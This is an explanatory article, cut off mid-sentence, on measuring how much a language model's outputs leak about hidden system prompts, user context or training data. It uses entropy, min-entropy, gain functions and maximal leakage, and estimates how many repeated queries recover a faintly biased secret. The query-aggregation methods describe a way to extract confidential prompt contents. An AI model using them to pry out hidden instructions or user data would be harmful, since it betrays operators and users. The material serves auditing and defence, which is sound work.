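# Measuring Small Information Leaks from Language Model Outputs with Quantitative Information Flow

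## What is a model leaking when its answers depend on something hidden?

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures how much an observer can learn about something hidden from a system's outputs. It began with ordinary programs and a standard called noninterference, which requires a program's visible outputs to be independent of its secret inputs. This turned out to be too strict for many programs. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) gives two examples of programs that cannot meet the standard and still be useful. A vote counter has to publish a tally, which depends on the ballots, and a password checker has to reject a wrong password, which reveals one thing the password is not. When a program has to leak some information, it is more useful to measure how much it leaks than to require that it leak nothing.

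The operator of a chatbot usually gives the language model instructions that users never see, and an assistant that handles someone's email may have a calendar or a bank password in the text it works from. The model computes each word of its answer from all of that text, including the hidden parts. Its answers can therefore depend on the hidden text without mentioning it, and an observer who knows how they depend on it can infer something about the hidden text from the answers.

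*Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) defines leakage as the attacker's uncertainty about the secret before seeing any output, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

### Secret, prior and channel

The secret, S, is a random variable representing whatever the observer wants to learn, such as a password, a system prompt, or a yes-or-no fact. The prior is the probability the observer gives each possible secret before seeing the output. The output, Y, is everything the observer then sees. The channel is a table with a row for each possible secret and a column for each possible output, where the entry p(y|s) is the probability of output y when the secret is s. Each row adds up to 1. For a deterministic program, every row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

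The leakage measures start from the joint distribution of secret and output, p(s) · p(y|s), which is the prior multiplied by the channel (*A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, 2025). The channel is a property of the system, but the prior depends on the observer, so a well-informed observer and an ignorant one may have different amounts left to learn from the same channel. If all the rows of the channel are identical, the system satisfies noninterference: the output has the same distribution whatever the secret is, and neither observer learns anything from it.

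An auditor can miss a leak by defining the output or the secret too narrowly. Chothia, Kawamoto and colleagues show both mistakes with toy programs in *Probabilistic Point-to-Point Information Leakage*. One program flips a fair coin and prints the result, then flips a second, secret coin and prints whether the two differ. Each printed value alone reveals nothing about the secret, but together they reveal it completely. For a chatbot, the output therefore has to be the whole conversation. Another program holds two secret coins and prints only whether they differ. An auditor who checks each coin separately finds no leak, even though an observer learns whether the coins match.

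The definitions also put no limit on the observer's computing power. Smith describes this as a worst-case viewpoint, in which output that narrows down the secret in principle counts as leakage even if working out the answer would take an impractical amount of computing. Studying a chatbot's replies and finding nothing therefore doesn't show that the leak is zero.

### A language model as a channel

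A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary, in which the word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it.

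The software usually picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 1 changes nothing. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. Greedy decoding, which engineers usually call temperature zero, always takes the most probable token.

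The secret is part of the text that the model reads. The software puts the system prompt in front of whatever the user types, so the model receives one string, and the user sees only part of it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a function that takes a prompt and a context and returns a probability distribution over responses. For a fixed prompt, this function is a channel, a table with one row per hidden context and one column per possible response. The table is too large to write out, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 responses of just ten tokens. But the model and the decoding settings determine every entry, and anyone who can read the token probabilities can compute the entry for any particular response.

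Changing the prompt changes the table. For the same set of secrets, a question about cooking and a question about the system prompt may behave very differently, and the observer chooses which to ask. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) considers programs with a secret input, a public input and a public output, and the user's prompt corresponds to the public input. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) applies this idea to chatbots, treating each reply as a function of the query, the hidden target and some internal randomness. It also counts anything else the provider shows, such as visible reasoning or token probabilities, as part of the output. A leakage figure for a model therefore means little without a statement of the prompts, the decoding settings and what the observer can see. It also matters whether the observer can adapt. *Quantifying information flow in interactive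 systems* (2019) notes that the basic definition describes a purely passive attacker who receives an output, whereas a chatbot user can choose each new prompt after reading the last reply.

A secret can also be in the model's weights. If the secret is whether a certain medical record was in the training data, the table has one row for "in" and one for "out", and the channel covers both training and text generation.

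### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

The usual measure of uncertainty comes from Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory. The entropy of the secret is

H(S) = Σ p(s) · log₂(1/p(s)),

where the sum runs over all possible secrets and the unit is the bit. Suppose a shop's chatbot has one of three discount policies in its system prompt: no discount, with probability 1/2, or 10% off, or 20% off, with probability 1/4 each. Then H(S) = ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits.

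Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer has seen the output:

H(S|Y) = Σ p(y) · H(S|Y=y).

A customer asks whether any discount is available, and the chatbot truthfully answers yes or no. After a "no" (probability 1/2), the customer knows the policy, so 0 bits of uncertainty remain. After a "yes", two equally likely policies remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore H(S|Y) = ½·0 + ½·1 = 0.5 bits.

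Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average reduction in uncertainty:

I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y).

Here it is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit. This is the quantity that people also call Shannon leakage.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the same number comes out of the calculation with the roles reversed:

I(S;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S).

H(Y) measures how unpredictable the output is to someone who does not know the secret, and H(Y|S) measures how unpredictable it is to someone who does. For a deterministic program, H(Y|S) is zero because the secret determines the output, so the leakage equals the entropy of the output. The chatbot above answers yes or no with equal probability, so H(Y) = 1 bit, which matches the earlier figure. Smith's example is a program that copies the last 5 bits of a random 32-bit secret into its output. The output has 5 bits of entropy, so the program leaks 5 bits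 of the secret and the other 27 remain unknown.

### Why a varied output is not a large leak

The shortcut fails when the system has randomness of its own. If the discount chatbot has eight equally likely ways of phrasing each answer, there are sixteen possible outputs, each with probability 1/16, so H(Y) = 4 bits. Someone who knows the policy still cannot predict the phrasing, so H(Y|S) = 3 bits. The leak is 4 − 3 = 1 bit, as before. If the chatbot instead always refused to discuss discounts, choosing among eight equally likely phrasings regardless of the policy, the output would have 3 bits of entropy and leak nothing. Smith rejects output entropy as a general definition of leakage for this reason.

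Most of the variation in a language model's output is noise. The distribution over the four candidate next words after "So long and thanks for" has an entropy of about 1.75 bits at temperature 1. A hundred tokens with that much entropy each would carry 175 bits, nearly all of which would be there whatever the system prompt contained. A leak of a thousandth of a bit would then be the difference between two entropies that both round to 175 bits.

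The identity still gives a way to think about the gap. *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to a model's next token, for purposes unrelated to security. H(Y) is the entropy of the average next-token distribution over all contexts, and H(Y|S) is the average of the entropies of the individual distributions. If every context gives the same distribution, the two are equal. The more the distributions differ, the further H(Y) rises above H(Y|S).

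Lowering the temperature removes noise. At 0.1 the entropy of the four-word example drops to about 0.3 bits, and under greedy decoding it should vanish, which would make the model a deterministic program. In practice, the model is only nearly deterministic. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran greedy decoding on 256 mathematics problems and found that swapping one software routine for a mathematically equivalent one changed the text of more than half the answers, while rerunning the same routine changed under 1%. The likely cause is rounding. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny numerical difference decides which is chosen, and the text diverges from there. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports similar variation across types and numbers of processors, and finds that higher-precision arithmetic nearly removes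 it. The channel therefore includes the machine that runs the model, and the near-ties where the machine matters most are also where a faint influence from a hidden prompt could change which token is chosen.

### Disclosure in words and dependence in the statistics

People who check models for leaks mostly look for disclosure in words. Fairoze and colleagues point out that the judges in privacy benchmarks read only the text and look for the secret verbatim, paraphrased or directly implied. Under the channel definition, a model leaks if its output probabilities change when the secret changes. Even a slightly longer reply or a preference for one synonym over another counts as a leak if it depends on the secret.

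Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in the stories, but one model given "violin" wrote about a slender stringed instrument and a bow. Another, given "patience" and told to avoid anything associated with it, wrote about a man hurling a plate at a wall and speeding off in his car. A story that avoids a topic because it is secret depends on the secret just as much as a story that hints at it.

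An alert reader might notice the violin in a single story. Other kinds of dependence can't be seen in any single text, because every output is ordinary whatever the secret is, and the secret changes only how often each output appears.

A transcript can also look alarming when the leak is zero. For example, a model asked for its system prompt may make one up, and this leaks nothing if the model would produce the same invention whatever the real prompt was.

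### Two running examples

In the first example, the model's answer depends only very slightly on a secret. The system prompt holds one secret bit, such as whether the company plans to raise its prices, and the observer thinks both values are equally likely. The observer asks a fixed, unrelated yes-or-no question, and the model answers with the following probabilities.

| Secret bit | "yes" | "no" |
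|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The observer may repeat the question in fresh conversations, and each answer is sampled independently. If the same model used greedy decoding instead, it would always answer "yes" for one value of the hidden bit and "no" for the other, so a single answer would reveal the bit.

The second example is a password checker. The secret is a six-digit code, and all million codes are equally likely. The observer types a guess, and the checker, which is deterministic, prints "correct" or "incorrect". Nearly every run prints "incorrect" and rules out one code in a million, but on rare occasions it prints "correct" and reveals the code. Mutual information averages over these two outcomes, which is one reason researchers also use Bayes vulnerability and min-entropy leakage, both based on the chance of guessing the secret in one try.

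An auditor can read the checker's table from its code, but an auditor who sees only the yes-or-no model's answers has to estimate its table from samples and should report the estimate's error. The standard way is to give a confidence interval, a range computed from the data by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. Chothia and colleagues attach such intervals to leakage estimates from trial runs of Java programs. Suppose an auditor sets the yes-or-no model's secret bit to 1, asks the question 1,000 times and gets 510 yeses. The 95% interval for the probability of "yes" runs from about 47.9% to 54.1%. It contains both the true probability, 51%, and the probability if the secret bit were 0, 49%.

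## How is leakage measured, and what counts as near zero?

Mutual information is the average number of bits of uncertainty about a secret that an output removes. Someone trying to break into an account cares more about the chance that the next guess will work. For small leaks, these two measures can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a leak may be near zero on one and substantial on the other.

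### The chance of guessing right in one try

Before seeing any output, the observer does best by guessing the most probable secret. The chance that this guess is right is the Bayes vulnerability of the secret:

V(S) = max_s p(s).

After seeing output y, the observer guesses whichever secret is now the most probable. The average chance of success is the posterior Bayes vulnerability:

V(S|Y) = Σ_y max_s p(s) · p(y|s).

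To compute it, take the largest entry in each column of the joint table and add them up. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the output improves the observer's chances:

min-entropy leakage = log₂( V(S|Y) / V(S) ).

One bit of leakage doubles the chance of a correct guess, and zero bits leave it unchanged. The name comes from min-entropy, log₂(1/V(S)), which Smith uses instead of Shannon entropy to measure uncertainty.

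For the discount chatbot, the best blind guess is "no discount", which is right half the time. Once the chatbot has answered, the best guess is right every time after a "no" and half the time after a "yes". The posterior vulnerability is therefore ½ + ¼ = 0.75, and the leakage is log₂(1.5), or about 0.58 bits. The mutual information is 1 bit.

Attackers often get more than one guess. Smith points out that m guesses succeed with probability at most m times the vulnerability, so if a practical number of guesses gives an attacker a serious chance, a single guess already gives a noticeable one.

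### Smith's case against mutual information

Smith's argument uses two programs, described here for a 64-bit secret with all values equally likely. The all-or-nothing program prints the whole secret if its last three bits are zero, and otherwise prints 1. The copying program always prints the secret's last nine bits.

Measured by mutual information, the copying program leaks slightly more than the all-or-nothing program, 9 bits compared with about 8.2. But the all-or-nothing program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the copying program leaves 55 bits unknown, which an attacker has almost no chance of guessing. Min-entropy leakage reverses the order, with about 61 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 9 for the copying program.

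Shannon entropy does give a guarantee about guessing, through Fano's inequality, but the guarantee is often weak. For the program that copies 5 bits of a 32-bit secret, the inequality implies that a guess fails at least 81% of the time, while in fact a guess succeeds only about once in 134 million tries. No one can strengthen the inequality much in general, because it is nearly exact for the all-or-nothing program with a long secret.

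A secret can have high Shannon entropy and still be easy to guess. Suppose a user's password is "password" with probability 1/2 and otherwise a random 256-bit string. Its Shannon entropy is about 129 bits, but its min-entropy is 1 bit. *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, an early follow-up, accepts Smith's conclusion for attackers who get a single try.

### The running examples in numbers

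With even odds on the hidden bit, the yes-or-no model's two answers are equally likely overall, so H(Y) = 1 bit. For someone who knows the hidden bit,

H(Y|S) = 0.51 · log₂(1/0.51) + 0.49 · log₂(1/0.49) ≈ 0.99971 bits.

The mutual information is the reduction in the bit's entropy from seeing the model's answer, about 0.00029 bits. A blind guess at the bit is right with probability 0.5, and a guess that follows the model's answer is right with probability 0.51. Min-entropy leakage is therefore log₂(0.51/0.5) ≈ 0.029 bits, about 100 times the mutual information.

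The gap comes from how each measure shrinks. Write the two probabilities as ½ + δ and ½ − δ, where δ is the bias. For small δ,

mutual information ≈ 2.89 · δ² and min-entropy leakage ≈ 2.89 · δ.

Entropy peaks when both values are equally likely, and the curve is flat there, so a small bias away from even odds reduces entropy very little. The chance of a right guess, however, rises in proportion to the bias. If the bias falls from 0.01 to 0.001, min-entropy leakage falls by a factor of ten and mutual information by a factor of a hundred.

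The password checker is deterministic, so its mutual information is just H(Y). With a six-digit code, "correct" has probability 10⁻⁶, and

I(S;Y) = 10⁻⁶ · log₂(10⁶) + (1 − 10⁻⁶) · log₂(1/(1 − 10⁻⁶)) ≈ 0.000021 bits.

The observer's chance of guessing the code starts at one in a million. With probability one in a million, the checker prints "correct" and the observer knows the code. Otherwise, the observer guesses one of the 999,999 remaining codes, which adds another one in a million to the chance of being right. The total is two in a million, double the starting chance, so min-entropy leakage is exactly 1 bit.

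The same doubling happens however long the password is. For a 64-bit password the mutual information is 2⁻⁶⁴ · (64 + 1.44), or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits, and min-entropy leakage is still exactly 1 bit.

| | Yes-or-no model | Six-digit code | 64-bit password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.00029 | 0.000021 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Min-entropy leakage (bits) | 0.029 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a right guess, before | 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
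| Chance of a right guess, after | 0.51 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

An auditor who accepts anything below 0.001 bits of mutual information would pass all three systems. If the limit were instead 0.1 bits of min-entropy leakage, the auditor would pass the model but fail both checkers, even though one wrong guess at a 64-bit password is no cause for concern.

Smith acknowledges a related weakness of min-entropy leakage, which can be the same for two kinds of query even when one reveals far more over repeated use. Suppose the checker instead told the observer whether the code was above or below the guess. A well-chosen comparison would leak 1 bit of min-entropy, the same as an equality test. But twenty comparisons are enough to find any six-digit code, while twenty equality tests raise the chance of guessing it to only 21 in a million. Mutual information shows the difference in a single query,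 because a comparison that splits the codes in half leaks 1 bit and an equality test leaks 0.000021 bits. It can therefore be the better warning for attacks that use many queries.

### When the secret is already easy to guess

Suppose the observer of the yes-or-no model is already 90% sure that the hidden bit is 1. The joint probabilities are then as follows.

| Secret bit | "yes" | "no" |
|---|---|---|
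| 1 | 0.459 | 0.441 |
| 0 | 0.049 | 0.051 |

The largest entry in each column is the one for 1, so the observer guesses 1 whatever the model answers. The posterior vulnerability is 0.459 + 0.441 = 0.9, which equals the prior vulnerability, so min-entropy leakage is exactly zero. The mutual information is about 0.0001 bits because the answer slightly shifts the observer's probabilities.

Min-entropy leakage can also be zero for much larger leaks. If the model's answer matched the hidden bit 85% of the time, the mutual information would be 0.15 bits, about a third of the initial uncertainty. A "no" would raise the probability that the bit is 0 from 10% to 39%, but the best guess would still be 1, so min-entropy leakage would be zero. It becomes positive only when the answers match the bit more than 90% of the time.

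Zero min-entropy leakage under one particular prior means only that no output gives an observer with that prior a better single guess at the secret. The output and the secret may still be dependent.

### Gain functions

An attacker might have goals other than guessing the whole secret in one try. Smith compares the all-or-nothing program with one that always prints all but the last three bits of the secret, and their min-entropy leakage is almost the same. If the attacker gets several guesses, the program that always hides three bits is worse, since eight guesses are certain to succeed. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be worse, because the attacker knows when it has printed the secret and can avoid guessing otherwise.

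Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, made the attacker's aim part of the definition. A gain function g(w, s) gives the value to the attacker of making guess w when the secret is s. The guess need not be a candidate for the whole secret. It can be a guess at one part or one property of the secret, or a list of several candidates. The formulas, as Romanelli and Palamidessi (2020), in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*, set them out, follow the same pattern as before. The prior g-vulnerability is the expected gain from the best blind guess:

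V_g(S) = max_w Σ_s p(s) · g(w, s).

The posterior g-vulnerability allows a different best guess for each output:

V_g(S|Y) = Σ_y max_w Σ_s p(s) · p(y|s) · g(w, s).

The g-leakage is log₂( V_g(S|Y) / V_g(S) ), but recent papers often drop the logarithm and report the ratio. If g is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) shows why the extra freedom is useful with the example of a cancer test. The test is positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 7% of those who don't, and 1 person in 125 has it. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9.4%, but the best single guess is still "no cancer", so min-entropy leakage is zero.

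An insurer looking for sick applicants would value the two guesses differently. Suppose a correct guess of "cancer" is worth 1 and a correct guess of "no cancer" is worth 1/124. Without the test result, either guess has an expected gain of 0.008. With it, the expected gain is 0.0072 from positives plus 0.00744 from negatives, or 0.01464. This is 1.83 times as much, so the g-leakage is about 0.87 bits, whereas the earlier measure gave zero leakage for the same test.

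Mutual information fits into the same framework if the attacker's "guess" is a probability distribution over the secrets and the gain is the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. The attacker then does best by reporting honest beliefs, and Alvim and colleagues show that the expected improvement after seeing the output equals the mutual information. *Axioms for Information Leakage* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2016) proves more generally that any leakage measure with certain intuitively reasonable properties is a g-leakage for some gain function. The choice between Shannon's measure and Smith's therefore depends on what the attacker wants.

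### Ratios and differences

Min-entropy leakage is a multiplicative measure, based on the ratio of two chances. Additive leakage is their difference, V_g(S|Y) − V_g(S). It is 0.01 for the yes-or-no model with even odds, 10⁻⁶ for the six-digit code checker, and about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for the 64-bit password checker, so the model leaks the most by this measure.

Alvim and colleagues illustrate the weakness of ratios with a system that raises the chance of a right guess from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁷⁰⁰. The leakage is 300 bits, but the attacker still has no realistic chance. They also describe a database of 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords, and a program that reveals one user's password. The leakage is 10 bits whether the attacker needs all the passwords or any one of them, but the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ in the first case and from about one in a thousand to certainty in the second.

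Differences can also mislead. Rises from 0.000001 to 0.300001 and from 0.4 to 0.7 are both differences of 0.3, but the first turns a hopeless attack into a promising one. In a footnote, Alvim and colleagues suggest, roughly, that a leak is significant only when both its ratio and its difference are large. By that rule, neither checker leaks significantly from one guess.

Additive leakage is also useful for financial questions. If g is measured in dollars, additive leakage is how much more the attacker can expect to make by seeing the output, which can be compared with the cost of the attack.

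Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that an observer's chance of guessing any secret correctly can rise by at most √(0.35 · I(S;Y)), with I(S;Y) in bits. At 0.00029 bits the limit is 0.01, which the yes-or-no model almost reaches. Because of the square root, a mutual information near zero can still allow a much larger rise in that chance. To guarantee a rise of no more than 0.001, the auditor needs mutual information below about 0.000003 bits.

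### Capacity and maximal leakage

All the figures so far depend on a prior, and a chatbot's operator rarely knows what users already suspect. Capacity removes the prior by taking the largest leakage over all priors. The largest mutual information is the Shannon capacity of the channel. The largest min-entropy leakage is its min-capacity, also called maximal leakage, and it has a simple formula:

maximal leakage = log₂ Σ_y max_s p(y|s).

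The maximum leakage over all priors is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the largest entries in each column of the channel, without multiplying by the prior. For the yes-or-no model this gives log₂(0.51 + 0.51) ≈ 0.029 bits, and for the checker log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. These match the earlier figures because those used a uniform prior, which always reaches the maximum.

The checker's Shannon capacity is one bit, although the mutual information for a uniform 64-bit password is only 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. An observer who already suspects one password with probability 1/2 learns the full bit by testing it. A measurement under the uniform prior would therefore badly understate what the checker reveals to someone with a good guess.

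Issa, Wagner and Kamath (*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, 2018) derive the same formula from a different starting point. They assume that the attacker wants to guess something related to the secret, but the designer doesn't know what. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the output could increase the attacker's chance of guessing correctly, across all such targets.

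This explains how maximal leakage can be 0.029 bits for the observer who was already 90% sure of the hidden bit, and whose min-entropy leakage was zero. Suppose the bit is 1 if the company plans a price rise, and a rise is equally likely to come in any of nine months. A competitor who wants to know the month has ten equally likely possibilities: no rise, or a rise in one of the nine months. A blind guess is right with probability 0.1. Guessing one of the months after a "yes" and "no rise" after a "no" is right with probability 0.1 · 0.51 + 0.1 · 0.51 = 0.102. That is 1.02 times the probability for a blind guess, exactly the factor that maximal leakage allows, so the output helps slightly with guessing the month even though it doesn't help with guessing the bit.

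The bound holds for many kinds of attackers. Issa and colleagues show that the formula stays the same if the attacker makes several guesses, needs only an approximate answer, or picks the target after seeing the output. Maximal leakage is also at least as large as g-leakage for every prior and every non-negative gain function, by a theorem from the gain-function literature.

Mutual information can't provide the same assurance. It never exceeds maximal leakage, but Issa and colleagues prove that maximal leakage can exceed any fixed multiple of it. Their proof uses a noisy bit like the yes-or-no model, for which maximal leakage is about 1/δ times mutual information, where δ is the bias. That ratio is about 100 at a bias of 0.01 and grows without limit as the bias shrinks. The gap is therefore widest in the low-entropy regime, where an auditor would most like to treat the two measures as interchangeable.

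This generality makes the measurement pessimistic, because it accounts for attackers who may not exist. Maximal leakage is also hard to estimate from samples when some secrets are rare. The worst case over priors is easy to compute only for some measures. For the additive gain in guessing the secret, Alvim and colleagues prove that deciding whether leakage under the worst prior exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

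### Rare outputs that reveal everything

The worst prior is not the worst output. Maximal leakage, like the other measures above, still averages over what the system might print.

Suppose a chatbot states the company's pricing plan outright in one conversation in a million and gives answers unrelated to the plan in all the others. With even odds at the start, mutual information is 0.000001 bits, and min-entropy leakage and maximal leakage are both about 0.0000014 bits. This chatbot scores far lower on all three measures than the yes-or-no model, even though it makes one customer in a million certain of the plan and the yes-or-no model never makes anyone more than 51% sure after one answer. With ten million conversations a day, the chatbot discloses the plan about ten times daily.

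Min-entropy leakage does catch the problem when the secret is hard to guess. If the chatbot recited a 64-bit key once in a million conversations, the chance of guessing the key correctly would rise from 5 × 10⁻²⁰ to one in a million. The min-entropy leakage would be 44 bits, although the mutual information would be only 0.000064 bits. But when the secret is easy to guess, such as a yes-or-no fact about a person, every average can be tiny.

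A pointwise measure gives each output a leakage of its own. One version is the logarithm of the largest factor by which output y raises the probability of any secret:

ℓ(y) = log₂ max_s ( p(y|s) / p(y) ).

For the yes-or-no model, both answers score 0.029 bits. For the six-digit checker, "incorrect" scores about 0.0000014 bits and "correct" scores 19.9 bits. Each score is the logarithm of a factor, and maximal leakage is the logarithm of the average factor, weighted by how often each output occurs. For the checker, "correct" multiplies the code's probability by a million but occurs one time in a million, so it contributes 1 to the average. "Incorrect" also contributes 1, so the average is 2 and the maximal leakage is 1 bit. Issa and colleagues use an average deliberately because they assume the designer will accept a revealing output if it is rare enough.

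A designer who wants to limit the leak from every output can take the maximum of ℓ(y) over all outputs, but this is too strict. Smith considers a worst-case measure of this kind, the number of guesses an attacker needs after the most revealing output. For a password checker that number is one, because "correct" leaves a single candidate. The measure therefore rates the checker as badly as a program that prints the password, and would rule out any login page that uses one.

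Bon, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive Privacy*, take a middle course by requiring the loss of privacy to stay below a limit κ except with some small probability δ (unrelated to the bias above). The chatbot that reveals the pricing plan meets this requirement only if δ is at least one in a million, so the provider has to state openly how often a disclosure may happen. Versions of differential privacy, the usual standard for publishing statistics about people, are special cases of this requirement.

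Their probability is taken over the randomness of the output, with the true secret held fixed. This matters for the checker because the observer has only a one in a million chance of seeing "correct", but that output is certain if the user's code is the one the observer types. Averaging over secrets makes the loss look small because it combines that user's loss with those of about a million others who lost almost nothing.

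Dynamic leakage is the leakage of a single run, measured after the output has appeared. A monitor could use it to decide whether to let a conversation continue. The obvious definition subtracts the uncertainty after the run from the uncertainty before it, but the result can be negative even when the observer has learned something about the secret. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* repeats an example in which a secret is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. The program's output rules out 00. The observer has learned the first bit, but now has two equally likely candidates instead of one very likely one, so the entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit and the computed leakage is −0.33 bits.

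The paper attributes the problem to using the prior both to guide the attacker's guess and to judge it, and proposes separating the two uses. Judged by what is known after the run, the attacker's old guess of 00 has no chance of being right and the new guess has a chance of one half, which is an improvement. Averages avoid this problem because the posterior probabilities, averaged over all outputs, equal the prior.

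### Matching the measure to the promise

If a provider promises that nobody will get into an account with the chatbot's help, the relevant figure is the chance of a correct guess after the conversation. It is best to report this chance alongside the leakage, because the leakage is 1 bit both for a harmless checker of a 64-bit password and for a program that fully reveals a fair coin flip.

An operator who wants to keep a long system prompt confidential may care about any part that leaks, even one that would never let anyone guess the whole text. Mutual information is a suitable measure in this case if all parts matter equally. If one line holds a credential and the rest is boilerplate, a gain function that assigns the value to that line measures the leakage more accurately.

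A provider that promises replies won't help anyone learn anything about a user's stored memories needs to measure maximal leakage, because it can't foresee what observers will know or want. If it instead promises that no conversation will disclose a diagnosis, an average of any kind is too weak, and it needs a limit on the leakage from every output or a stated probability of failure.

If every possible secret has nonzero prior probability, mutual information and maximal leakage are both zero exactly when the output is independent of the secret, so the choice between them matters only when some leakage is allowed. For example, a limit of 0.001 bits of mutual information allows an observer to guess a fair hidden bit correctly up to 51.9% of the time, while the same limit on maximal leakage allows up to 50.03%.

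## Why do very small leaks matter?

One answer from the yes-or-no model takes an observer from 50% sure of the hidden bit to only 51%. But the observer can ask again in a fresh conversation, and every answer adds a little evidence about the same bit.

### How a faint bias adds up

The observer's best strategy is a majority vote: ask the question n times and guess that the bit is 1 if most of the answers are "yes". Suppose the bit really is 1. The expected number of yeses is 0.51n, which is 0.01n more than half. The count also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.51 · 0.49 · n), or about 0.5√n. Dividing the expected lead by the chance variation gives

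z = 0.01n / (0.5√n) = 0.02√n.

The lead grows in proportion to n, while the chance variation grows only in proportion to √n, so the lead eventually exceeds the variation. For large n the count is close to normally distributed, and the vote is right with probability Φ(z), the probability that a normal variable is less than z standard deviations above its mean. An accuracy of 99% requires z = 2.326, so √n is about 116 and n is about 13,500.

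| Responses | Accuracy of the vote | Sum of the single-response leaks (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.00029 |
| 100 | 58% | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 2.9 |
| 13,500 | 99% | 3.9 |
| 23,000 | 99.9% | 6.6 |

A common shortcut gets from the leak to the number of responses without the normal distribution. The chance of a wrong vote falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), and since z² = 0.0004n, this is e^(−0.0002n). The number 0.0002 is also the mutual information of one answer, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (0.00029 bits × 0.693). Setting e^(−nI) equal to the tolerated error and solving for n gives

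n = ln(1/error) / I = 4.605 / 0.0002 ≈ 23,000.

This is 70% more than the observer needs, because the exponential describes how fast the error falls and leaves out a factor that makes it smaller. After 13,500 responses e^(−nI) is still 6.7%, while the true error is 1%. In general the exponent is the Chernoff information, a measure of how quickly repeated samples separate two distributions:

C = −ln min_λ Σ p(y|1)^λ · p(y|0)^(1−λ), with λ between 0 and 1.

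For the yes-or-no model, the minimum is at λ = ½, and C = −ln(2√(0.51 · 0.49)) ≈ 0.0002, the same as the mutual information. *Distinguishability and Accessible Information in Quantum Theory* describes the resulting exponential as an upper bound on the true error, so 23,000 responses are enough but more than necessary.

The number of responses the observer needs grows as 1/δ², where δ is the bias, so reducing the bias from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the number to 1.35 million. Lowering the temperature helps the observer here. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, a temperature of 0.3 raises the probability of the more likely one from 51% to 53.3%, and about 1,200 responses are enough.

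A phrase that appears only under one value of the secret reveals the secret much faster. Suppose the model uses some phrase in 1% of its responses if the bit is 1 and never if it is 0. The observer guesses 1 if the phrase appears and 0 otherwise, and is wrong only if the bit is 1 and the phrase appears in none of the n responses, which has probability ½ · 0.99ⁿ. That drops to 1% after about 390 responses. The yes-or-no model takes 13,500 responses, even though its probabilities differ by two percentage points rather than one.

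### When more answers stop helping

In *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information*, Wu, Issa and colleagues (2020) start from a bound on total leakage. If the responses are independent given the secret, their total mutual information with it is at most the sum of the single-response leaks. The same holds for maximal leakage. Total mutual information also can't exceed the entropy of the secret, so the sums in the last column of the table soon become impossibly large, reaching 3.9 bits for a one-bit secret. The sum reaches 1 bit after about 3,500 responses, when the observer has actually learned about 0.6 bits and guesses correctly 88% of the time, because later responses mostly repeat information from earlier ones. Wu and colleagues prove that the gap between the actual leakage and the secret's entropy closes exponentially, at a rate equal to the Chernoff information.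 With several possible secrets, the pair that is hardest to tell apart sets the rate. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (2024) extends this kind of result to min-entropy leakage and g-leakage.

The cap can be lower than the secret's entropy. The discount chatbot says "yes" whether the discount is 10% or 20%, so repeating the question never reveals which one applies. The total leak stays at 1 bit of the secret's 1.5 bits.

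All of this assumes that the secret stays the same and that each answer is a fresh draw. Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini, in *Asymptotic Information Leakage under One-Try Attacks*, make the same assumption for an attacker who watches n independent runs and then makes one guess. For a chatbot it can fail in several ways:

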